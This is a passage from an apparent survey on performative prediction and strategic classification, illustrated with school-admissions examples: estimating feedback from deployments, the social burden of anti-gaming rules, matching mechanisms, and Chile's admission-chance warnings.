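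2. Deploy the model with all parameters at zero and record n more observations. These show the population without feedback.
3. For any candidate θ, simulate its population by adding the estimated shift to the observations from step 2. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss.

When each case has about as many measurements as the model has parameters, this method needs roughly d/Δ observations, compared with d²/Δ² for trial changes. In the loan simulation, a few thousand were enough. The method also lost only a little accuracy under very strong feedback, where the theory no longer guaranteed success. But the simulated applicants changed their features in exactly the linear way the method assumes, so the simulation provides little evidence of how well it would work with real people.

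In the sibling example, two rounds with exact counts are enough to find the feedback strength, ε = 0.2, and the optimum, 0.167. But if the district deploys θ = 0 one year and θ = 0.3 the next, with 1,000 children a year, the estimate of ε has a standard error of about 0.07. If the estimate is one standard error too high, at 0.27, the calculated optimum is 0.217 and its excess risk is 0.0015. The stable model's excess risk is only 0.0010, so a district of this size could do worse by deploying its calculated optimum than by deploying the stable model.

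More data would fix that error, but not an error in the assumed form of the response. Suppose home visits win over more families as θ rises to 0.1, but beyond that the staff have no hours left, so raising θ further has no effect. A district that tries only 0 and 0.1 sees a perfectly linear response and deploys 0.167. Its risk is 0.2378, worse than the 0.2360 it would have had if it had kept its old model at 0.1. The true optimum in this case is 0.12, and the district could have discovered the problem only by trying a value above 0.1.

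Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic that combines the two kinds of error. The excess risk of a plug-in method is at most a misspecification error, which never shrinks, plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. A bandit search has no misspecification error, but its sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and 10,000 observations, these rates are 0.01 and 0.43, ignoring constants. A district with so little data is usually better off with a roughly correct response model than with none. It could choose a simple statistical form, as here, or derive the response from families' costs and incentives.

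### Learning the effect of predictions from records

A district that has used a model for years might hope to learn the response from its records without any new trials. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), work out when this is possible. They consider outcome performativity, in which only outcomes react to predictions. The quantity they want is

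M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, rather than a selection of people who happened to receive that prediction.

The obstacle is that most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose the district has only ever deployed θ = 0.1, and 62% of sibling children enrol. The extra 12 points above one half could come from any of these combinations:

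| Baseline effect of a sibling | Feedback strength ε | Stable θ | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.400 |

All three fit the records perfectly, however many children the records cover. The stable value is nearly the same in all three, but the optimal value more than triples across them. This is a practical reason to prefer stability when nobody knows how strong the feedback is.

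Adding the old prediction to a regression as another feature doesn't solve the problem and can increase the error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated outcomes using features from US census data. When the old prediction was a fixed linear function of the features, the regression attributed everything to the prediction. It then failed badly on data from a new model, even when the true effect of predictions was zero. Leaving the prediction out gave smaller errors. The researchers also identify three situations in which including it works.

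The first is when the old predictions contained some randomness. Any prediction the new model would give a person must have had some chance under the old model. In the simulations, with 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. But adding noise deliberately can be unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation rules out. A district with fewer home visits than interested families can more easily randomize, by allocating the visits by lottery and recording who entered and who won.

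The district can also estimate the effect of a visit by comparing families on either side of a cutoff. If it visits every family scored at 50% or above, families at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, but only those at 51% get a visit. If enrolment rises smoothly with the score on each side and jumps by 6 points at the cutoff, the jump is the effect of a visit, provided that nothing else changes suddenly there. With 200 families close to the cutoff on each side, the standard error is about 5 points, so one year's data would be weak evidence of an effect. The estimate also applies only to families near the cutoff. Using it for a family scored at 90% requires assuming that the effect of the prediction simply adds to the effect of the features.

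The third situation arises when the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose the direct effect of distance on enrolment is linear, but the model's predictions curve with distance. Any curve in actual enrolment must then come from the predictions. If enrolment curves a fifth as sharply as the predictions do, the effect of a prediction is 0.2. This estimate requires no experiment, but it depends entirely on the direct effect being linear. If parents' reluctance to travel grows faster at longer distances, the district will mistake the resulting curve for feedback.

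All three routes require the district to have stored the predictions it made at the time, which few public datasets include. They also assume no spillovers between people, so they don't apply to seats at an oversubscribed school.

Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo, whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite, showed that a single simple model of the response can be enough to find the best predictor for every loss in a suitable class. A district with randomised records would therefore not have to collect the data again if it later changed its mind about which errors mattered most.

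### One admissions round a year

For a district with a ten-parameter model and one admissions round a year, the requirements compare as follows.

| Method | What the district must assume | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial changes | Convex performative risk | 11 to measure the slope in every direction, so 220 for 20 steps |
| Bandit search | An upper limit on sensitivity | 4,096 times as many to halve the average excess risk |
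| Plug-in, linear response | The form of the response | At least 11 |
| Learning from records | No spillovers, and usable variation in past predictions | None beyond those on record |

The first two are not feasible, and the third would take 11 years, which is too long because the neighbourhood would change in the meantime. The simplest remedy is to vary fewer things. If a district keeps its model fixed and varies only how strongly it acts on the predictions, it has one parameter to study and can estimate a linear response from two rounds.

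A district can also try several versions in the same year. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests deploying slightly different policies side by side, as when a firm varies its prices between local markets. A district could vary its letters or visits between neighbourhoods. Enrolment will also differ between neighbourhoods for other reasons. If those differences have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, comparing one neighbourhood with another can't reveal an effect of 4 points. With ten neighbourhoods chosen at random for each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions' averages falls to about 2.2 points.

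A staggered rollout removes some of the remaining noise. Suppose ten neighbourhoods get the new letters this year and ten get them next year. Enrolment at the local school falls from 60% to 54% in the first group and from 60% to 58% in the second. The second group's fall shows what would have happened without the letters, so their estimated effect is 4 points. But if the groups share schools, families who leave one school in response to the letters may take seats that families in the other group wanted. The second group's 2-point change is then partly an effect of the letters, and the estimate is wrong. A district can reduce this problem by grouping neighbourhoods that compete for the same schools and giving each whole group the same version, though it then has fewer groups to compare.

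Simulators can replace real deployments if the planner knows the response well enough. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a planner could then run any number of rounds without affecting the real population. School admissions are unusually well suited to this because the district knows the assignment algorithm exactly and can rerun it on any set of rankings, as a simulator of New York's high school admissions does. But the district has to guess how the rankings would change. If the guess is wrong, the simulator has the same flaw as a plug-in method, and running it thousands of times won't reveal the error. Pilots can supply estimates of how families respond, and the simulator can then work out who gets which seat when everyone responds at once.

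### How certain a retrained model is

A district that publishes a forecast would normally attach a margin of error. The standard formula treats the data as independent of earlier forecasts, which is false under feedback. Li and colleagues derive a correction for models that a planner retrains repeatedly. For a single number, suppose each refit adds sampling error with variance σ², and a change of 1 in the current forecast changes the next by b. After t refits the variance is

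V_t = σ²(1 + b² + b⁴ + … + b^(2(t−1)))

At the school where applicants = 432 − 0.8 × forecast, b is −0.8. If each count has an error with a standard deviation of 10, the forecast's standard deviation after three refits is about 14. A district that ignored the feedback would publish a 95% interval of plus or minus 20, but its actual coverage would be about 83%.

This interval is for the forecast that the same number of refits would have reached with unlimited data. To cover the stable forecast, Li and colleagues widen it by 2B(εβ/γ)^t, where B is an upper limit on the size of both the starting and stable forecasts. With B = 500 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the extra margin is still 107 applicants after ten refits. With a sensitivity of 0.25, it falls to about 1 applicant after five. A district can therefore realistically get a useful interval for the stable forecast only when feedback is weak.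 The theory doesn't cover the optimal forecast.

Li and colleagues estimate b from data by deploying one extra version of the model for each parameter, with that parameter slightly altered. They propose deploying these versions in different local markets. They also adapt prediction-powered inference, which combines a few known outcomes with many predicted by another model and uses the known ones to correct the predictions. A district could survey a few hundred families about a new boundary and predict the other families' answers. In simulations with 2,000 predicted outcomes, the method's confidence intervals were narrower than those from known outcomes alone, and their coverage approached the intended 90% as the number of known outcomes grew. The sensitivity in those simulations was only about 0.02, so they hardly tested the method under strong feedback.

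### Changing people makes them harder to learn about

Pilots can also mislead because families in the pilot may respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how far a model trained on a sample can be trusted in the whole population when both the sample and the population react to it. In their worst case, the sample's response makes the predictions come true, but the population's response makes them fail. This could easily happen with school places. Suppose a school has 100 spare places and the district tells 50 pilot families that it has room. All 50 apply and get in, so the forecast was right. When the district then tells 2,000 families the same thing, 400 apply and most don't get a place.

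Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on the error that hold for any sufficiently gradual response. The limits grow with m/n, the share of the sample that changes in reaction to predictions. They also grow with each round of retraining on the changed sample, exponentially if the feedback is strong enough. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

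They illustrate this with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes the predictions less likely to come true. The researchers took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and found that 1,816 (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that if a model were retrained on the changed sample, its loss in the original population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this and the changes for 0.29. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so a change in 3% of people was enough to make the guarantee very loose.

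Rodemann and colleagues call this an illustration because a real application would require records of past predictions. People's circumstances also change for many other reasons in the two weeks after they lose a job, and the count of 1,816 doesn't distinguish those changes from reactions to a prediction.

A second exercise simulated a training programme for another 41,585 people who had lost their jobs. It assigned the people with the highest predicted risk to training, varied the share trained from 1% to 50%, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The guarantee weakened as the programme trained more people, meaning that the upper limit on the error rose. The error itself may not rise, because an agency that knew its training always worked could account for it, whereas the limit has to allow for any response of the same size.

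For the tightest guarantee, Rodemann and colleagues recommend deploying the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the later samples only to estimate how many people will react. That estimate requires a random sample, so a pilot in one willing neighbourhood would not be enough. The model with the tightest guarantee may not be the most accurate. In the sibling example, the stable model that retraining would reach has a lower performative risk than the model fitted to the old data.

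## When people adapt to the decision rule

To fit a response from few deployments, a planner needs some idea of its form. People's incentives can supply one. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who can change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described it as a game:

1. An institution publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features.
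2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
3. The institution applies the rule to the changed features.

If acceptance is worth 1, each person chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Someone whom the rule would reject looks for the cheapest change that gets them accepted, makes it if the gain exceeds the cost, and otherwise does nothing. The institution wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before they changed anything.

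The formula gives a complete distribution map because it predicts exactly which features the institution will see, given the original population, the costs and a rule. The institution moves first and can work out in advance how people will respond, so its best rule is the performatively optimal one.

### A selective school

Suppose a school wants pupils who would score at least 80 on its entrance test without coaching. A seat is worth 1 to every family. Coaching costs 0.1 per extra point and raises the score but not the pupil's ability. Families will therefore pay for up to 10 extra points, assuming they go ahead when they would only break even. There are 400 applicants, ten at each whole score from 60 to 99.

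If the school sets the cutoff at 80, every pupil with a true score of at least 70 gets in, including 100 who aren't qualified. If it raises the cutoff to 90, only pupils with a true score of at least 80 can reach it.

| Bar | Lowest true score admitted | Unqualified pupils admitted | Qualified pupils rejected | Average cost for a qualified pupil to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
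| 85 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 95 | 85 | 0 | 50 | 0.600 |

When the bar rises from 80 to 81, the ten pupils at 70 give up and fall back 10 points, while the 100 pupils from 71 to 80 each go up by one. Scores move by a total of 200 points across 400 applicants, so the sensitivity of this map is 0.5.

Retraining would raise the bar from 80 to 85 and stop there, short of the optimal bar of 90. With a bar of 80, 110 pupils score exactly 80 and only ten of them are qualified, so the refitted rule rejects them all and sets the bar at 81. The same thing happens each year until the bar reaches 85. By then 60 of the 110 pupils who score exactly at the bar are qualified, so rejecting them all would add more mistakes than it removed. A bar of 85 is therefore stable, although the school still admits 50 unqualified pupils. Every bar from 86 to 90 is also stable.

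Real institutions look at many features, which makes the best rule harder to compute. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where the cost of a change is a value assigned to the new features minus a value assigned to the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Coaching costs fit this description. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so researchers expect that no fast method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that even finding a local optimum is intractable under a standard assumption.

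### Who pays for an accurate rule

At a bar of 90, the school makes no mistakes, but qualified pupils with true scores from 80 to 89 have to buy coaching to get seats they deserved anyway. A pupil at exactly 80 spends the full value of the seat. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that qualified people need to pay for acceptance the social burden:

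B(f) = E[minimum cost of acceptance | qualified]

The last column of the table gives this figure. "The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that moving to features that indicate a better outcome costs more the better that outcome is, and that moving to worse ones costs nothing. Under that assumption, every rule is equivalent to a bar on the indicated outcome. A rule can become more accurate only by raising the bar, and a higher bar never reduces anyone's cost of being accepted.

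In the example, families spend the same total on coaching, worth 55 seats, whether the bar is 80, 85 or 90. The families of unqualified pupils pay all of it when the bar is 80, and the families of qualified pupils pay all of it when the bar is 90. A school with only 200 seats would have little choice but to set the bar at 90, because 300 pupils reach 80. It would then admit the same pupils that a bar of 80 would admit without coaching.

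Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a bar somewhere between the two extremes. They give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. If its rule is too easy to game, aid goes to people who don't need it, but if the rule is strict, the people least able to supply proof have to supply the most. They also show that the stable bars form a range with the most accurate bar at the top, so an institution can lower the burden by choosing a lower bar that is still stable. In the school example, lowering the bar from 90 to 85 would cut the burden by almost three quarters but lead to 50 mistakes.

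The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their features. Suppose half of the applicants, evenly spread over the scores, come from families for whom each point costs 0.2, perhaps because the parents work evenings and can't help. These families will raise a score by only 5 points. A bar of 90, which is right for the first group, rejects 25 qualified pupils from the second. Lowering it to 85 corrects this but admits 25 unqualified pupils from the first group, and any bar in between makes some errors of both kinds. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove that when one group has higher costs and the institution must use one rule for everybody, every sensible rule errs only by accepting unqualified people with low costs and rejecting qualified people with high costs.

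Helping the second group with its costs can leave pupils in both groups worse off. Suppose the school uses a bar of 85 and then offers to pay half of these families' coaching bills. Both groups now pay 0.1 per point, so the school can raise the bar to 90 and make no mistakes. A pupil from the second group with a true score of 84 used to pay 0.2 for one point and now pays 0.6 for six. No pupil in either group gains, and most of those who get in by coaching pay more. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the institution's own best plan is to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raise the bar from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off. The harm comes from the higher bar. If the school had been using 90 from the start, the same help would have let in the 25 qualified pupils it was rejecting.

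A decision rule can burden groups unequally even if they face the same costs. Milli and colleagues analysed 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raises its minimum score to guard against gaming therefore asks more of creditworthy Black applicants. The gap in burden widened as the minimum rose, for every cost per point that the researchers tried. They used real scores but assumed the costs, so the size of the gap is not an estimate of borrowers' actual costs.

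### Gaming and improvement

All these results rest on the assumption that coaching raises a pupil's score without making the pupil any more qualified. If the points instead came from learning the material, the 100 pupils who climbed from the 70s to 80 would belong at the school. The school would then make no mistakes with a bar of 80, and a bar of 90 would discourage those pupils from learning enough to belong there. The right bar depends on what a pupil has to do to gain a point.

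Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can encourage the kind of effort it wants. In their main example, a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. Studying helps with both, but a pupil can also cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online. The teacher sees only the two marks and can choose only how to weight them.

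Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework. If the test has weight w and the homework 1 − w, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, an hour of cheating adds 3w, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3(1 − w). Study raises the final grade most if w is between one third and two thirds, but if the teacher counts only the test, students who want the highest grade will cheat.

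Now suppose that cheating and looking up answers each add 5 points an hour. To encourage study, w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so no weighting works. A pupil can swap two hours of study, worth 4 points on each mark, for an hour of cheating and an hour of looking up answers, worth 5 points on each. Any rule that rewards higher marks will reward the swap. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such swap exists, a weighted sum of the features can bring about the effort the evaluator wants, and that more complicated rules can't succeed where every weighted sum fails.

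A pupil who is too far from the bar won't respond. In the school example, pupils in the 60s do nothing when the bar is 80, but they would work to reach 70 if that earned an equally valuable reward. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for choosing such targets so that people improve as much as possible.

The teacher knows which activities count as learning, but an institution working from records often doesn't. Suppose a school's records show that pupils who attended a Saturday reading club did better later. The club may have taught them to read well, or it may have attracted families who already read a lot. Both explanations fit the records. Giving applicants credit for attending would produce better readers if the first explanation is right, but only a fuller club if the second is. *Strategic Classification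 is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem of this kind. More admissions records of the same type won't solve it, but the school could solve it if the club allocated its places by lottery.

Miller, Milli and Hardt show that the same difficulty affects the cost functions in earlier work. The social burden theorem, for example, assumes that only changes that indicate a better outcome are costly, and checking this requires knowing what the changes do. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also lets true outcomes change along with people's features. Its learning method has to predict how people will change both the features that affect the outcome and those that only correlate with it, and how the outcomes will change as a result. People may not know which features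 are which. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who are unsure of both the rule and the causes, like a parent who pays for the reading club believing that it works.

Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare tool that counts past use of public services, such as food stamps, towards a family's risk score. Families who fear a high score may stop asking for help they need.

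### When people don't respond perfectly

The formula for people's responses assumes that everyone knows the rule and the costs and never miscalculates. In the example with a bar of 80, this gives an odd pattern in which nobody scores between 70 and 79 and 110 pupils score exactly 80. The assumption can also make the population change in jumps. If all 400 pupils had a true score of 70, a bar of 80 would lead them all to raise their scores by 10 points, but a bar of 80.1 would leave their scores unchanged. Such a jump rules out any finite sensitivity, so the convergence theorem for retraining wouldn't apply. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proposes models in which people respond with some noise. If pupils misjudge the cost of coaching by varying amounts, some give up at each small increase in the bar and the response becomes gradual.

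The best bar depends heavily on how many people respond. If only a quarter of the pupils consider coaching, a bar of 80 admits 25 unqualified pupils. A bar of 90 admits none but rejects 75 qualified pupils who never considered coaching. In this example, 90 is the better bar only if more than half of the pupils consider it.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this kind of mistake over-defence. They apply prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, to strategic classification. According to prospect theory, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If families felt every cost twice as strongly, they would pay for only 5 points, and a school that set its bar at 90 would reject 50 qualified pupils. The opposite mistake, under-defence, can happen when people do more than the standard model predicts because they exaggerate a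 small chance of success or strongly fear rejection. If families were willing to buy 15 points, a bar of 90 would admit 50 unqualified pupils. An institution therefore has to measure people's biases before it can tell which way to move the bar.

People may also copy each other. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who look for accepted people similar to themselves and change their features to match. A pupil's response then depends on whom the school admitted before and whom the pupil knows. Two pupils who have the same score and would find it equally hard to change their features may behave differently because only one has a neighbour at the school. The simple distribution map no longer works, because the decision rule alone doesn't determine the population.

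Knowledge of a rule also spreads over time. Milli and colleagues give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share tricks for gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that an institution could start with the bar it would set if nobody gamed the rule, then raise it gradually as people learn. Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence. Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan both point out that people can work out a rule from its decisions, and secrecy gives people with inside knowledge an advantage.

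An institution could try to learn people's responses as it goes, but it normally sees only the changed features. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies applicants who arrive one at a time. In one of its algorithms, the institution sometimes announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever their features, so the applicant has no reason to change them. If some available rule would make no mistakes, the algorithm's expected number of mistakes grows only with the square root of the number of applicants. But the institution has to know in advance which changes people can make, and a selective school can't often promise a seat to whoever comes next.

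### When families can change their rankings

A family can also change its ranking of schools in response to a rule, at no expense or effort. This can get the family a better placement under immediate acceptance (also called the Boston mechanism), because each round's admissions are final.

Suppose three schools, North, South and West, have 100 seats each and settle ties by lottery. Of 300 families, 200 prefer North to South and 100 prefer South to North. Each family values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.6, and West at 0.

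If everyone ranks honestly, half of the 200 families who want North get in. The rest go to West because South fills up in the first round, so ranking honestly is worth 0.5 on average to a family that prefers North. If one of these families lists South first instead, it is almost certain to get a seat worth 0.6. This stops working if too many families do it. If 50 of them list South first, the chance of getting into either school is 67%, which is worth 0.67 to those who still list North first and only 0.4 to those who switched. The two choices are worth the same on average when about 12 families switch, which is how many would switch if every family accurately forecast the others' choices.

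A district could try to predict these misreports and correct for them, as an institution does in strategic classification. Deferred acceptance instead removes the reason to misreport. In the same town, if each family has one lottery number for all schools, North admits families with roughly the best half of the numbers and South those with the best two thirds. A family that truthfully lists North first has a 50% chance of a seat there and a 17% chance of one at South, for an average value of 0.6. If it lists South first, it has a 67% chance of a seat there, which it values at 0.6, for an average value of 0.4.

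| System and behaviour | Average value, families who prefer North | Average value, families who prefer South | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, everyone honest | 0.50 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Immediate acceptance, accurate forecasts | 0.53 | 0.89 | 196 |
| Immediate acceptance, 80 families wrongly avoid North | 0.63 | 0.56 | 182 |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | 0.60 | 0.67 | 187 |

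Deferred acceptance is worse here for families who prefer South, because they lose their near-certain seats. Immediate acceptance has the higher total if families forecast accurately, but the lower total if their beliefs are wrong enough. In the third row, 80 families who prefer North think they have no chance there and settle for a 56% chance at South, when they would have had an 83% chance at North.

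New Haven, Connecticut, used a school choice system that rewarded strategic ranking. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families there about their chances of admission. Families' beliefs differed from their true chances and helped to predict how they ranked schools. Using the survey, the researchers estimated that, given these mistaken beliefs, switching to deferred acceptance with honest rankings would make families better off on average. They would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed that the beliefs were accurate.

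That estimate assumes that families will rank schools honestly once it is in their interest, but they may not. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) ran what they describe as the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents as participants. They recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, divided them between three assignment systems, and had groups of 18 compete for 18 seats at seven imaginary schools. Each parent knew their priority at each school, how many others had it as their top choice, and how much money a seat there would earn them, from £55 for the best school to £2 for the worst.

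Only 26% of the parents under deferred acceptance submitted their true ranking. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 88% passed a quiz on how the system worked. Parents commonly moved schools that seemed out of reach down the list, or moved popular schools up. University students, whom the researchers tested for comparison, ranked honestly about as rarely but made more obvious errors. When their best school was certain to admit them, 33% of students failed to rank it first, compared with 4% of parents. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to rank honestly.

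Of the 108 parents under deferred acceptance, about 80 misreported. Most of these misreports made no difference, but 14 parents ended up at a worse school as a result, and none gained. The other two systems are designed to produce better matches overall but can reward misreporting. Parents misreported about as often under them but did themselves more harm. Under the system that minimises the average position of the assigned school on families' lists, 41% of parents hurt themselves by misreporting and 6% gained. The experiment did not include immediate acceptance, but Freer and colleagues note that participants in earlier studies misreported much more under it than under deferred acceptance.

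These results support deferred acceptance as protection for families, but they also suggest that submitted rankings can mislead forecasters. A district that treats those rankings as true preferences may misjudge what families would choose under a different plan, especially if many leave out or demote schools they think they can't get into. The 26% figure may not apply to real admissions, because parents choosing for their own children have more time, more at stake and friends to ask.

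Deferred acceptance also doesn't stop families from changing other features that affect their priority. They can move closer to a school that gives priority to children who live nearby, or pay for coaching if a school gives priority to high scores.

### Schools that game the predictions

Schools also have an incentive to adapt, because a school that takes part every year can influence the data behind later predictions by changing how it treats its present pupils. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a simulation. A model predicts how well each child would do at each school from the results of similar past pupils, families use the predictions to rank schools, and the schools then decide how much to help the pupils they get. Using predictions this way is plausible. In 2008 researchers ran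 focus groups to test SmartChoice, a recommender that used predictions of a child's progress to help parents choose a school.

In the simulation, pupils arrive with a level from 0 to 5, and any school can bring any pupil up to 5. A school's utility from a pupil is the pupil's final level minus 0.95 for each level the school adds. A pupil who arrives at level 4 is worth 5 − 0.95 = 4.05 to the school, while one who arrives at level 0 is worth 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. The school still gains from helping the second pupil, but it much prefers the first. If it helps weak pupils a little less, their results fall, the model predicts worse results for similar children, and their families rank the school lower. Stronger pupils then take more of the seats.

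When there were as many seats as pupils and places were assigned by deferred acceptance with a lottery, a school that cut its help for weak pupils while the others behaved honestly raised its payoff by over 50%. Deferred acceptance gave no protection because families ranked schools honestly but relied on manipulated predictions. In a two-school version, each school responded to the other by cutting help further, until neither gave weak pupils any. Both schools ended up worse off than before. Pupils' average results fell by 43.2%, and the entire loss was among those who had arrived with the lowest level.

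The simulation makes such manipulation unusually easy. Its schools are equally good and its default predictions contain almost no noise, so a tiny fall in results is enough to change a family's ranking. Real families also care about distance, siblings and friends. Manipulation produced a larger gain when predictions were more accurate and families trusted them more. When Ionescu and colleagues added 10% noise and had families give the predictions only half the weight, the gain was no longer significant under immediate acceptance or under a system in which families choose in random order.

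Distorting predictions brought no benefit when pupils chose schools in order of their entry level, since strong pupils then got their preferred seats anyway. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that designers consider letting schools express their preferences openly. In a public system, that would mean selecting pupils by ability, which many districts use lotteries to avoid. A district could instead judge schools on how far pupils progress from their starting level, so that neglecting the pupils who have furthest to go would count against a school.

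## Telling families their chances of admission

Families also want predictions about themselves. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, report that roughly 90% of the applicants they surveyed in Chile and New Haven said they needed information on their chances of admission. An admission-chance tool supplies it as follows:

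1. The district takes a set of applications, from last year or from the current round so far, along with each applicant's priorities.
2. It runs the assignment algorithm on them hundreds of times, with small random changes to the pool or the lottery numbers.
3. It counts how often an applicant with given priorities gets a seat at each school. If families already know their lottery numbers, it counts separately for each number. The family sees the result as a probability, a rating or a warning.
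4. The family may change its list, which changes the pool that the probability came from.

Suppose a school with 100 seats admits purely by lottery number, lowest first, and 200 children applied last year. Before the draw, each child has a 50% chance. After the draw, if the district simulates admissions and redraws the other applicants at random for each run, a child at the 40th percentile of lottery numbers gets in about 99.8% of the time, one at the 50th percentile 50%, and one at the 60th about 0.2%.

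Suppose the tool tells every family with a number up to the 40th percentile that a seat is almost certain, and 60 families who hadn't planned to apply do so. Another 80 with numbers in that range would have applied anyway, so 140 children compete for 100 seats and 40 miss out. The forecast was right for last year's pool, but it is wrong this year because publishing it led more families to apply.

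### Why beliefs matter under deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance gives families no reason to misreport the order in which they prefer schools, so it might seem that they don't need to know their chances. But a family can rank only the schools it knows about, and getting to know a school takes time. Arteaga and colleagues model this as a search. For a school that would go at the bottom of the list, the value of finding it is

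p × u × R

where p is the family's believed chance of a seat there, u is what the seat is worth compared with getting no place, and R is the believed chance that every school already on the list turns the child down.

Suppose a family has listed two schools and has a true chance of 50% at each, so R, the chance that both reject it, is 0.25. Its chance at a third school is also 50%, and a seat there is worth 0.6. Finding the third school is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.075. If the family wrongly believes its chance is 80% at every school, R falls to 0.04 and finding the third school seems worth only 0.019. If the family thinks another school visit is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 0.05, it will stop looking because of its over-optimism, though it would have continued had it known its true chances.

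Optimism can also encourage search, because it makes the new school seem easier to get into. This effect can outweigh the discouraging one if the list is short and the new school is hard to get into. Arteaga and colleagues prove that beyond a certain level, more optimism always reduces the value of adding a school to the bottom of the list.

In Chile, a family can find its risk of getting no place by multiplying its chances of rejection at each school, because each school holds its own lottery. If a child has a 50% chance at each of three schools, the risk is 12.5%. New York typically uses one lottery number per child at every school. If the three schools there have the same cutoff, a child rejected by one is rejected by all three, so the risk is 50%. A family that doesn't know its number could therefore badly underestimate its risk by multiplying, even if it had the right chance for each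 school.

### What Chilean families believed

Chile began centralising admissions in 2016 and uses deferred acceptance with no limit on how many schools a family can list. Even so, families list about three schools on average. From 2018 to 2020, 21% of applicants got no place in the main round, although 42% of the seats in the average applicant's area were still empty afterwards.

In 2020 the education ministry surveyed families after they had applied but before they knew their results, and 48,929 (13% of those it contacted) completed it. Only 17% said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well, compared with 64% for their first choice. When asked about a school that didn't exist, 3% claimed to know it well. The most common reason for not listing more schools, given by 35%, was that the family expected a place at one already on the list.

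Many of these families misjudged their chances. Applicants who faced any real risk believed, on average, that they had a 76% chance of a place, but their true chance averaged 44%. Families with almost no chance put theirs at close to 70%.

### The Chilean warnings

The ministry worked with ConsiliumBots, a non-governmental organisation founded by Christopher Neilson, one of the study's authors. Its software simulated each local assignment 500 times, using the previous year's applications for the first few days of a round and the applications submitted so far after that. If a family had at least a 30% risk of getting no place, they saw a message as soon as they clicked "submit", telling them that many families were applying to the same schools and suggesting they add more schools to their list.

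Arteaga and colleagues measured the warning's effect by comparing applicants on either side of the 30% risk cutoff. They used about 41,500 applicants whose risk was within 10 percentage points of the cutoff. Just below it, where applicants received no warning, 20% added a school. The warning raised this share by 21.6 percentage points.

| Outcome | Average effect on warned families | Effect on families who added schools because of the warning |
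|---|---|---|
| Schools added | 0.34 | 1.6 |
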